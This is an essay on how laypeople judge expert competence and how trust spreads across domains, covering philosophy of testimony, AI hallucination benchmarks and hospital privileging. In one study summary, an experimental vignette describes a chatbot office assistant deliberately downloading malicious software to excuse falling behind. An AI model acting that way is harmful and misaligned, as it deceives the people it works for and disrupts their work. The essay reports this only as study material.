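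Hills has the stronger case when there is time to think and little depends on an immediate answer. Eleanor could ask her friend to explain. If the explanation convinced her, she would understand why eating meat is wrong and would no longer need to defer. Jäger thinks a good authority should give this kind of help. Enoch's argument is strongest when someone has to act before they understand. Suppose the patient's father is unconscious on a ventilator and her family must decide within hours whether to keep him there. An old friend, whose moral judgement she has good reason to prefer to her own, tells her that continuing would wrong him, but she doesn't quite see why. If she gets it wrong, her father will suffer for it, and in Raz's terms that makes it more important to decide correctly than to decide for herself. If the decision were about her own stent, she would be the one taking the risk,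 and her claim to make it herself, even badly, would be much stronger.

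## How a non-expert can tell who is competent in what

A patient who defers to her cardiologist needs some reason to think he is usually right about hearts. She can't get it by checking his reasoning, because she would hardly need him if she could. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that much of what people know rests on experts in this way. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but has the evidence for neither. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he studied.

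Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson who has good reason to think that an expert has good evidence also has good reason to believe what he tells her. But it is hard for her to find out whether he has good evidence. The right questions may expose a few obvious quacks, but to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can ask other doctors about the local cardiologists, but then she depends on those doctors too. Hardwig accepts this, since even a second-rate expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That is little help to a patient whose two cardiologists disagree. Hardwig discusses her problem only in a footnote, which just says that she should not make her own diagnosis.

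Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is about how a layperson can decide which of two experts to trust. Goldman thinks Hardwig was too quick to call a layperson's trust blind. Even if she doesn't share either expert's reasons, she may have her own reasons for thinking that one of them knows more. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

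### Judging by the argument

Suppose a patient hears two cardiologists argue about her treatment, one recommending a stent and the other tablets alone. Goldman would call most of what they say *esoteric*, meaning that the patient can't tell whether it is true. She doesn't know what the trials found or how to read the scan, and she can't judge how strongly the cardiologists' claims, if true, support either treatment. She would need expertise in cardiology to decide between them on the argument alone.

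Goldman suggests a way round this circle. If the first cardiologist has a reply to every point the second makes, and the second has no reply to the first, a non-expert may infer that the first knows more about stents without judging any of the points herself.

This is weak evidence, because she can tell that he replied but not whether the reply was good. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A good performance may also show only that someone is generally quick and articulate, and a man who answers fluently about stents may be just as fluent about share prices.

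### When agreement counts

The patient could instead ask ten more cardiologists. Whether their agreement should persuade her depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as he is, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him gives no more reason to believe him than his word alone.

He shows why with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the patient needs a stent, and suppose that a cardiologist, X, believes H. How much this should move her depends on how likely he would be to believe H if it were true, divided by how likely he would be to believe it if it were false. If he is right nine times out of ten in either case, the ratio is 9, and a patient who started with no view should now be 90% confident. When a second cardiologist, Y, agrees with X, she should multiply the odds by a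 second ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

If Y copies X every time, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 90%. She also stays at 90% if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y reaches his own view independently and is also right nine times out of ten, the ratio is 9, the odds become 81 to 1, and she should be almost 99% confident. Many real cases fall in between. If Y would agree with X 95% of the time when X is right and 50% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.9 and her confidence should rise to about 94%.

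A small group can outweigh a large one if its members reached their opinions independently. Suppose ten cardiologists recommend a stent, but nine of them adopted the tenth's opinion, while two others each examined the patient independently and advised against it. If each independent opinion is 90% reliable, the ten count as one opinion and give odds of 9 to 1 in favour, while the two give 81 to 1 against. Combined, the odds are 9 to 1 against the stent, so the patient should be 90% confident that the two are right. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

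A novice who relies on agreement between experts needs some evidence that they reached their views independently, such as separate examinations. Goldman adds that a second expert's opinion also counts if he listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found that they failed. A patient can ask whether the second cardiologist looked at her scan before he read the first one's report, but she will find it much harder to learn whether the same professor trained them both.

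The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts formed their views independently unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field often share influences. Clinical guidelines support his point, since one of their purposes is to make doctors agree. A thousand doctors who follow the same guideline may be giving excellent advice, but a patient should count it as one opinion and look at how carefully the guideline's writers weighed the evidence.

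Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement among experts, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic to the field. A certificate in cardiology names a domain, and a patient can understand it without knowing any cardiology. But it is only as reliable as the examiners' own knowledge, since a school of astrology can also hold examinations. Goldman mentions a 1994 critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who questioned whether mental health professionals, despite their many credentials, have real expertise.

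### Interests and results

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests without knowing anything about the subject. If one of the cardiologists part-owns the clinic that would fit the stent, the patient has a reason to prefer the other's advice. In a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which Goldman cites, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that money distorted the findings, but it is large enough to give readers a reason to check who funded a report.

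Evidence of bias, such as a financial interest, can lower trust in one expert, but it can't show that another is competent. A patient's brother may have no financial interest in stents and also know nothing about them. Comparing experts within a field won't reveal a bias they all share, such as a habit of overstating evidence to attract funding.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can sometimes score a cardiologist's past answers without knowing cardiology, because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could assess at first. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that this person has a way of knowing that other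 people lack. She can reach a similar conclusion about a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one drug from all those available.

Once novices have confirmed that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. Hardwig's chain of experts can therefore start with a check made by people outside the profession.

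A track record is also specific to a domain, because correctly predicting eclipses shows competence in astronomy and nothing else. In medicine, the results are hard to see. A patient can measure whether her tablets lower her blood pressure, but she can't observe the heart attack they may have prevented. To learn whether such tablets prevent heart attacks, she needs trials comparing many treated and untreated people, and she has to trust whoever ran them. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally know the track records of the experts they are judging.

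An excellent record in cardiology doesn't make a cardiologist an authority on every question in the field. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* describes this as an additional challenge for laypeople. The expert is usually best placed to say how sure he can be of a particular answer.

### Experts who signal their limits

Karen Jones builds this kind of openness into her account of trustworthiness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she first defines a basic form, which always concerns a particular person and domain. A cardiologist is trustworthy for a patient about her heart if he is competent in that domain and would treat her counting on him as a compelling reason to do what she is counting on him to do. Such a reason is hard to outweigh, though an emergency elsewhere in the hospital might do so. He need not feel affection for her, but fear of a lawsuit would not be enough, because he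 would stop making the effort once the threat was gone.

A doctor could meet this definition without any patient knowing it. Jones thinks trustworthiness is of no use to people who can't detect it, so she adds a more demanding form, *rich trustworthiness*. Under her 2012 definition, which Alfano and Huijts quote in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, a richly trustworthy person can be counted on in at least some domains and is willing and able to signal reliably which ones they are.

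Rich trustworthiness takes more skill than basic trustworthiness. The doctor has to judge her own competence accurately and know how other people will read her behaviour. Jones observes that people send signals about their competence whether they want to or not. A skin specialist's white coat may suggest to a frightened visitor that she can deal with chest pain. If she is richly trustworthy, she won't simply walk past him. Jones says that richly trustworthy people indicate when trust in them is misplaced and invite the other person to withdraw it. They signal mostly by what they do.

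Jones's definition describes the expert a novice should hope to find, but doesn't enable her to recognise one. A fraud can wear a doctor's coat and speak with the same assurance. Jones excludes him by including the word "reliably", but the patient still has to find out whose signals are reliable. Jones says certification boards can help, and these are an example of Goldman's third source.

### Experts outside their field

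Honest experts also mislead people when they misjudge where their competence ends. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes *epistemic trespassers* as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence.

Linus Pauling is a well-known example of an expert who made claims outside his field. He won a Nobel Prize for his work in chemistry and a second for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested high doses, concluded that they did neither, and dismissed him as a crackpot. He accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers financed his campaign for the vitamin and made fortunes from selling supplements.

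Pauling was a great scientist, but knowing that would have misled a non-expert about cancer, because his credentials and record were in chemistry. Goldman's sources of evidence would have worked much better on the narrower question of whether Pauling was competent to judge cancer treatments. The researchers who had run trials disagreed with him, and the manufacturers' money was another reason for caution.

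Pauling had fairly clearly left his own field. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common where this is harder to see, on what he calls "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, for instance, involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A specialist in one of these can address the question without noticing how much of it lies outside her training.

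Patients also ask questions that span more than one field. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner for her heart needs a hip operation and asks whether to stop taking the drug. Her cardiologist knows the risks of stopping it, and her surgeon knows the risks of operating while she takes it. Either might give her a confident answer, but she would learn more by asking each one which part of the answer comes from their own field.

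Ballantyne accepts that experts may investigate questions outside their own fields, but objects mainly to their holding confident opinions on them. One remedy is to acquire the missing expertise. When neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to see how it bore on the question. Few people have time for this, so the usual remedy is to send the question to someone else.

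### What a referral shows

When a family doctor says a patient's heart murmur is outside his expertise and sends her to a cardiologist, he gives her the kind of signal Jones describes. A fraud has little reason to do this, since it usually means losing a customer. The patient learns that her doctor recognises at least one of his limits, so she has more reason to believe him the next time he says he can treat her himself.

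A family doctor's choice of cardiologist is also evidence that the cardiologist is competent. Alfano and Huijts give two reasons for trusting someone recommended by a person you already trust. Someone competent in a field is usually better than average at judging who else is competent in it. And someone who cares that you depend on him is unlikely to knowingly send you to a person who will let you down. They think other evidence can outweigh these reasons. The first reason is weaker for a family doctor, because cardiology is only partly his field, but he may have seen how his earlier patients fared with the same cardiologist.

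A doctor may refer a patient for reasons unrelated to his competence, such as a referral fee or a wish to be rid of someone difficult. Patients can learn the most about his limits when he treats what he can and refers the rest. If he referred everyone, they could learn nothing about his limits from a referral, and he would be of little use as a doctor.

### Whether AI systems signal their limits

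The same standard can apply to language models. A model may write about heart murmurs, tax and medieval law in the same confident tone, so its tone is a poor guide to its competence in each. But a model that gave an answer when it could answer correctly, and "I don't know" when it couldn't, would be doing part of what the selective doctor does.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and business. The company created the test because rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones gives developers an incentive to build models that attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a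 correct one. The current version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000 (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

The figure that gets most attention is the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know, though its name suggests the share of the model's answers that are false.

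Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the difference. At its highest setting, it answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result on the test. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57% (12 of the 21 in every 100 questions that it didn't answer correctly), although only about 13% of its full answers were wrong (12 out of 91).

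Rates for other leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
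| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | October | 4% |

A model that knows a lot may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. But a model can be both knowledgeable and restrained. Gemini 4 Carbon led the test in late October and gave a wrong answer in only 11% of such cases. Developers can also reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the older set of questions had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

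A low rate alone doesn't make a model worth consulting, because a model that declined every question, like a doctor who referred every patient to someone else, would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the three lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

Which model is better for a user depends partly on whether she can check its answers. A cautious model might get 60 questions in 100 right, get 4 wrong and decline 36. It would get far fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.2, but only about 6% of the answers it gave would be wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's. Someone who has to act on an answer without checking it might reasonably prefer the cautious model.

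The test measures calibration, the match between confidence and reliability, only coarsely, because it records whether a model answered and counts a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. An overall rate also reveals little about the domains that Jones's definition requires an adviser to signal, since a model might rarely guess about law but constantly guess about medicine.

Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of net scores by domain, with colours that rank each model against the others in that domain. A patient could use it to see which models do relatively well on health, but not how often a model guesses. A net score of 30 in health could come from a model that got 30% of the questions right and declined the rest, or from one that got 60% right, got 30% wrong and declined 10%. The second model has a hallucination rate of 75%.

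## Whether trust and distrust stay within their domain

A patient who finds that her cardiologist knows little about rashes can still trust him about her heart. If she finds that he chose her tablets to earn a manufacturer's fee, she will probably start to doubt his other advice. D'Cruz argues that trust is generally easy to confine to a fairly narrow domain, but that distrust is harder to confine.

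His argument depends on what the distrust is about. Doubts about someone's skill can stay limited to that skill, but he thinks even these tend to spread. Suppose an acquaintance offers to rewire your house and you refuse. She has invited you to trust her, so you probably distrust her rather than just having no opinion of her. You may suspect that she doesn't know the limits of her skill, in which case you can't rely on what she tells you about her plumbing skills either. If you think she makes such offers recklessly, your distrust spreads further, and if you think she is reckless because she doesn't much care what happens to you, you can trust her with very little.

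Distrust spreads across subjects more readily than trust does, largely because trust requires both competence and willingness to help, and usually only competence varies by subject. A patient's brother may be devoted to her, but that isn't enough for her to trust him to read her heart tracing. If she learns that a doctor doesn't care about her, however, she loses something she needs to trust that doctor on any subject.

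Even distrust of this kind can have limits. D'Cruz allows that people may reasonably rely on someone for certain tasks at work while doubting his character. D'Cruz also credits Naomi Scheman with the point that a woman might distrust a racist police officer in all his dealings with her, but not with people of his own race. Hawley ties distrust to commitments, so on her account, even after learning of the fee, the patient wouldn't distrust her cardiologist about her savings unless he offered to invest them.

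### Dog experts and dog novices

In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, the psychologists Koenig and Jaswal (2011) tested both halves of this asymmetry in two studies, each with 32 three- and four-year-olds. In the first, an experimenter introduced two women on video and said that one was an animal doctor who knew a lot about dogs. This woman then named the breeds of four dogs, while the other made obvious remarks such as "That's a brown dog." Half the children were then shown new dogs, and the other half unfamiliar objects. They chose which woman to ask for a name and, when the women gave conflicting names, which one to accept.

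The analysis covered only the children who had twice identified the expert correctly. For dogs, 12 children chose her 64% of the time, more than the 50% expected by chance. For objects, 14 children chose her 44% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

In the second study, the experimenter said that one woman knew less about dogs than anyone, and the woman called each dog a cat. The other woman made only neutral comments, such as "That's a nice one." The children preferred the neutral woman 65% of the time for dogs and 67% of the time for objects. Their distrust of the first woman thus extended from dogs to objects, whereas trust in an expert had not extended beyond the expert's domain.

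This is what we would expect from D'Cruz's claim, though the samples were small and the statistical test comparing the two studies only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The children's behaviour may also have been sensible. Both test tasks involved naming things, and a woman who calls a dog a cat has got a common word wrong, which is a reason to doubt her other words. But knowing what a Basenji is doesn't help anyone name a gadget. Koenig and Jaswal suggest instead that the children gave more weight to bad information about a person than to good, as adults often do.

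Children don't always confine expertise to its domain either. In an earlier study by Taylor and colleagues, which Koenig and Jaswal discuss, four-year-olds tended to say that a child known as an "animal expert" would know how a carburettor works. Children may expect an expert on a broad subject like animals to know more outside that subject than someone who only knows about dogs.

### Political allies and coloured shapes

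Adults can carry an impression of someone from one domain into another even when they have direct evidence that it doesn't apply there. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans recruited online to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". Participants didn't know that there was no rule to learn. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four "sources", which were presented as earlier participants but were computer programs.

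Two of the sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on 20%. In each pair, one source classified about 80% of the shapes correctly and the other about 50%, no better than guessing. Participants then classified 120 more shapes, expecting a bonus for doing well. For each shape, they could consult one of two sources. If participants had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

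| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated skill at shapes (0–100), experiment 1 | Rated skill, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Agrees on politics, guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Disagrees on politics, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Disagrees on politics, guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Both accuracy and politics influenced the 97 participants in the first experiment and the 101 in the second. In the first, participants consulted the guesser who shared their politics significantly more often than the accurate source who didn't. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded guesser as better at shapes than the accurate source who disagreed with them politically.

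Participants had seen each source classify about 20 shapes. If a source got 16 right, someone who kept count and had no prior opinion could put the odds at about 47 to 1 that it was one of the 80% accurate sources and wasn't guessing. Only a very strong belief that political allies are good at classifying shapes would outweigh that. More likely, participants lost count, with four sources to remember and politics mixed in, and their view of who was sensible affected their memory of who was right.

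The experiments included no politically neutral source, so they can't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. If the effect came mainly from disagreement lowering trust, the result is another case of distrust spreading, which supports D'Cruz. The samples were also selective, because participants could continue only if they could tell almost perfectly which sources were similar to them. More than a third failed that test in each experiment, and those who passed may have been paying unusual attention to politics.

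D'Cruz's explanation also assumes that people can keep doubts about competence separate from doubts about motives. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* gives some reason to question this. Participants read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser. They saw experts who had made a mistake as less moral, even though the texts said that every expert had first examined the case carefully. They also saw experts as less skilled when those experts were motivated by profit. If an honest mistake makes a doctor seem less moral, people can come to doubt everything he says when they should doubt only his competence in one area.

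### When spreading is reasonable

Trust and distrust can reasonably spread from one domain to another, because honesty and care matter whatever the subject. A patient whose cardiologist has falsified a scan report would be foolish to trust that cardiologist about side effects.

A confident error can reveal two faults. The woman who calls a dog a cat doesn't know about dogs, and she speaks confidently about things she doesn't know. The second fault, unlike the first, isn't limited to dogs. If she had said "I don't know much about dogs", she would have shown the same ignorance but also some awareness of her limits, like a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist. A correct answer about dogs reveals little except knowledge of dogs. A careful person might therefore let distrust spread further than trust without giving negative evidence any extra weight.

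Evidence of good character should also carry over to other domains. If a cardiologist calls a patient to admit that he misread her scan, she has more reason to believe other things he tells her, but not to let him do her wiring, which takes skill as well as honesty.

Doubt should spread to a new case only if its cause would also operate there. The manufacturer's fee is a reason to question the cardiologist's advice on other products that companies might pay him to use, but hardly a reason to question his advice to walk more. Whether a source agrees with someone about the voting age has no plausible connection with how well that source classifies shapes. People with nothing else to go on might treat agreement as a very weak sign of good sense, but the participants had a record of each source's answers.

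Distrust can also spread from one person to others. Jones calls this "spillover", and D'Cruz gives the example of people who stir up distrust of refugees by dwelling on dramatic but unrepresentative cases. What leads one person to commit a crime seldom applies to everyone in the same group. Such distrust is hard to correct because, as Trudy Govier says in a remark D'Cruz quotes, people who distrust someone tend to interpret even good behaviour as misleading.

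### From one AI system to another

People seem especially ready to generalise in this way about AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared reactions to failures by algorithms and by people in government work, across 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

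On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and in a sample of 202 people with a background in technology. This doesn't show that distrust of an algorithm spreads from one subject to another, because both algorithms did much the same work.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to see algorithms as all alike. In one study, 403 people judged software that calculated unemployment benefits. Without further information, they rated the second algorithm 5.28 and the second person 4.39. When the story added that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, no longer a significant difference.

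These comparisons had no group that read about no failure, so the gap could partly reflect an existing low opinion of algorithms. The study of different contractors is good evidence against this, since a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the extra information. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help, but this result is harder to interpret because participants may have expected the person to catch mistakes.

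The research predates the widespread use of chatbots. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), a newer pair of experiments, did include a neutral story for comparison. About 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. The bad behaviour made people think worse of the assistant and of similar assistants in general, and this spread did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

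In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, an AI's misconduct lowered opinions of all AIs, but a human's misconduct did not lower opinions of all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may also be that people have already met so many humans that one story about Ezal could hardly change their view of humans in general. And since the experiment both added the name and widened the group, we can't tell which change kept one human's misconduct from lowering opinions of the rest.

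Generalising from one AI's mistake to another AI is reasonable when they share whatever caused it. Chatbots built on the same language model may well make the same mistake, but different states' benefit systems probably won't, because, as Longoni and colleagues point out, agencies develop their own or buy them from different companies.

### From one task to another

Trusting an AI on one task because it did well on another is like trusting a cardiologist about savings. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

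In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these expectations on a much larger scale. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements. Its questions came from 79 tasks in subjects including law, mathematics and literature.

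For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, was unlikely to affect what they expected in arithmetic. This looks more like trust within domains than the 2023 result does, though a single answer may be too little evidence to change anyone's mind. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. The researchers trained a program on the survey to predict when people would revise, and it gave an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both probabilities may be too high, because the survey deliberately included many pairs likely to change people's minds, but the greater effect of wrong answers matches the experiments with children.

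People who generalise in this way can be worse off with a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user recognises the first model's limit and asks it 100 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. She assumes that the second can do any mathematics and asks it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If wrong answers do enough harm, she would have been better off with the weaker model, even though it gave her fewer right answers.

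Something similar may have happened with real models of the time. Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's predicted expectations. When wrong answers counted no more heavily than missed opportunities, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When the scoring assumed a user who would rely on a model only if she was 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. The gap was narrow, and the expectations came from the prediction program, not from people who had used these models. Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes, and the researchers expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about AI.

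One source of these errors is that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and from its successes on tasks humans find hard. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus. But an AI can fail at something easy and still perform well overall, so people may reject a useful system because of an easy mistake, or adopt a poor one because it did something hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy".

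*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) credits Vafa and colleagues with showing that people are good at predicting how well a person will do one task from how well they did another, but poor at predicting this for a language model. If so, people can misplace their trust in AI even when they are as careful with it as they are with each other, because they apply what they have learned from dealing with people.

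The way a model presents its answers could make this worse. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some products show users these steps or a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text resembling human reasoning encourages users to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. This is plausible, but they don't test it with an experiment.

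Most of these AI studies recorded what people said they believed, which may differ from what they would do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbots significantly more trustworthy than the human advisers, but their donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions.

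## How institutions limit what experts may decide

A patient who trusts doctors too broadly may still be fairly safe in a hospital, because the hospital limits what each doctor may do. She may assume that any cardiologist can fit a stent. If hers isn't permitted to fit one there, the hospital should stop him before her mistake can harm her. Such rules spare patients a judgement they are badly placed to make, but patients then depend on whoever writes and enforces the rules.

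### Privileges, one procedure at a time

A medical licence lets a doctor practise medicine in general. To treat patients in a US hospital, the doctor also needs *clinical privileges*, the hospital's permission to perform particular procedures or provide particular kinds of care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained the process to state inspectors in *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004).

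A hospital's medical staff, the doctors and other practitioners responsible for the quality of care, first lists what each category of practitioner may do. The list should contain only activities that most people in the category can perform and that the hospital can support. A cardiologist then requests privileges, which are permissions to perform activities on the list. The medical staff examines his training, recent work and patients' outcomes for each privilege, because his ability "must be assessed and not assumed". It takes anything he isn't competent to do off his list. It then sends its recommendations to the hospital's governing body, which alone can grant privileges. The hospital tells the departments where he works what he may do.

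CMS doesn't let hospitals grant any privilege on the basis of a specialist certificate alone, so a hospital has to consider more than the credential a patient would probably rely on. It also can't grant a privilege for a procedure it doesn't carry out, however skilled the doctor is. Privileges usually don't transfer between hospitals, according to the *SNMMI/ACR/ASNC/SCMR Joint Credentialing Statement for Cardiac PET/MRI*. This inconveniences doctors who move, but a good result with a stent depends partly on the team and equipment supporting the doctor.

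Hospitals observe practitioners more closely for a period after granting them new privileges. The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation, accredits more than 80% of US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, it tells hospitals to evaluate how a practitioner performs under every new privilege, regardless of certification, experience or reputation, so even a famous surgeon who changes hospitals is evaluated.

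After that, the hospital keeps collecting data on the doctor's work and may use it to limit or revoke privileges, as *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* notes. Privileges also expire. CMS's letter required a new appraisal at least every 24 months. Meldi and Ford (2023) report in *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations* that the Joint Commission now allows three years, unless the law sets a shorter period.

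Hospitals often fail to follow these rules. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that 973 of the Joint Commission's 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025 led to findings against the standards for medical staff. Many findings concerned paperwork, such as incomplete patient histories, but those about the scope of privileges rose from eighth to fifth most common. Inspectors found practitioners giving sedation or joint injections without the privilege to do so, and some had asked for a privilege the hospital never granted.

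These figures count inspections, so they don't measure how often patients are treated by someone working outside their privileges. They do show that having a privilege list doesn't ensure that staff follow it. Software can block an AI agent from opening a file it has no permission to read, but usually nothing stops a doctor from giving an injection outside their privileges. Vargas recommends that hospitals randomly check the procedures staff have performed against the privileges they hold, but this would catch a breach only after the procedure.

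### Entrusting trainees by degrees

A doctor in training becomes competent by treating patients, so she can't wait until she is competent before receiving any privileges. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education at Utrecht, proposed a more gradual method. His *entrustable professional activities*, or EPAs, are units of professional work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown enough competence. The examples in *How can Entrustable Professional Activities serve the quality of health care provision* (ten Cate, 2022) range from giving a vaccine to covering an intensive care unit for a weekend.

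An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a piece of work that requires several competencies, or abilities. Ten Cate compares it to sending a child out for milk. The child has to ride a bike, watch the traffic, find the shop and pay, but the parents entrust the whole errand, so they have to decide whether the child can manage all of it together.

For each activity, the trainee has one of five levels of permission:

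1. She may be present and observe.
2. She may act with a supervisor in the room.
3. She may act with a supervisor who is elsewhere but quickly available.
4. She may act without supervision, apart from general clinical or managerial oversight.
5. She may supervise others.

Supervisors decide throughout the day how closely to supervise a trainee, for instance by leaving the room while the trainee finishes an examination, but each decision covers only that occasion. A committee makes lasting changes to the level of supervision after reviewing many observations from different people. Its decision gives the trainee what ten Cate calls a "mini-license" for one activity at a stated level of supervision.

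The levels can change throughout a career. Ten Cate illustrates this with an invented doctor. The table shows her level for five of her activities, which he labels with letters.

| Activity | In training | Early career | Mid-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| J | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| K | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| L | none | 3 | 4 |
| Z | none | none | 4 |

She qualified as a specialist without reaching level 4 in activity H, so at first she had to work in a team with a colleague who had reached it. She later stopped doing activity J and would need a supervisor in the room if she resumed it. She also spends half a day a week on activity Z, which comes from a quite different specialty. A patient could not learn any of this from her specialist certificate.

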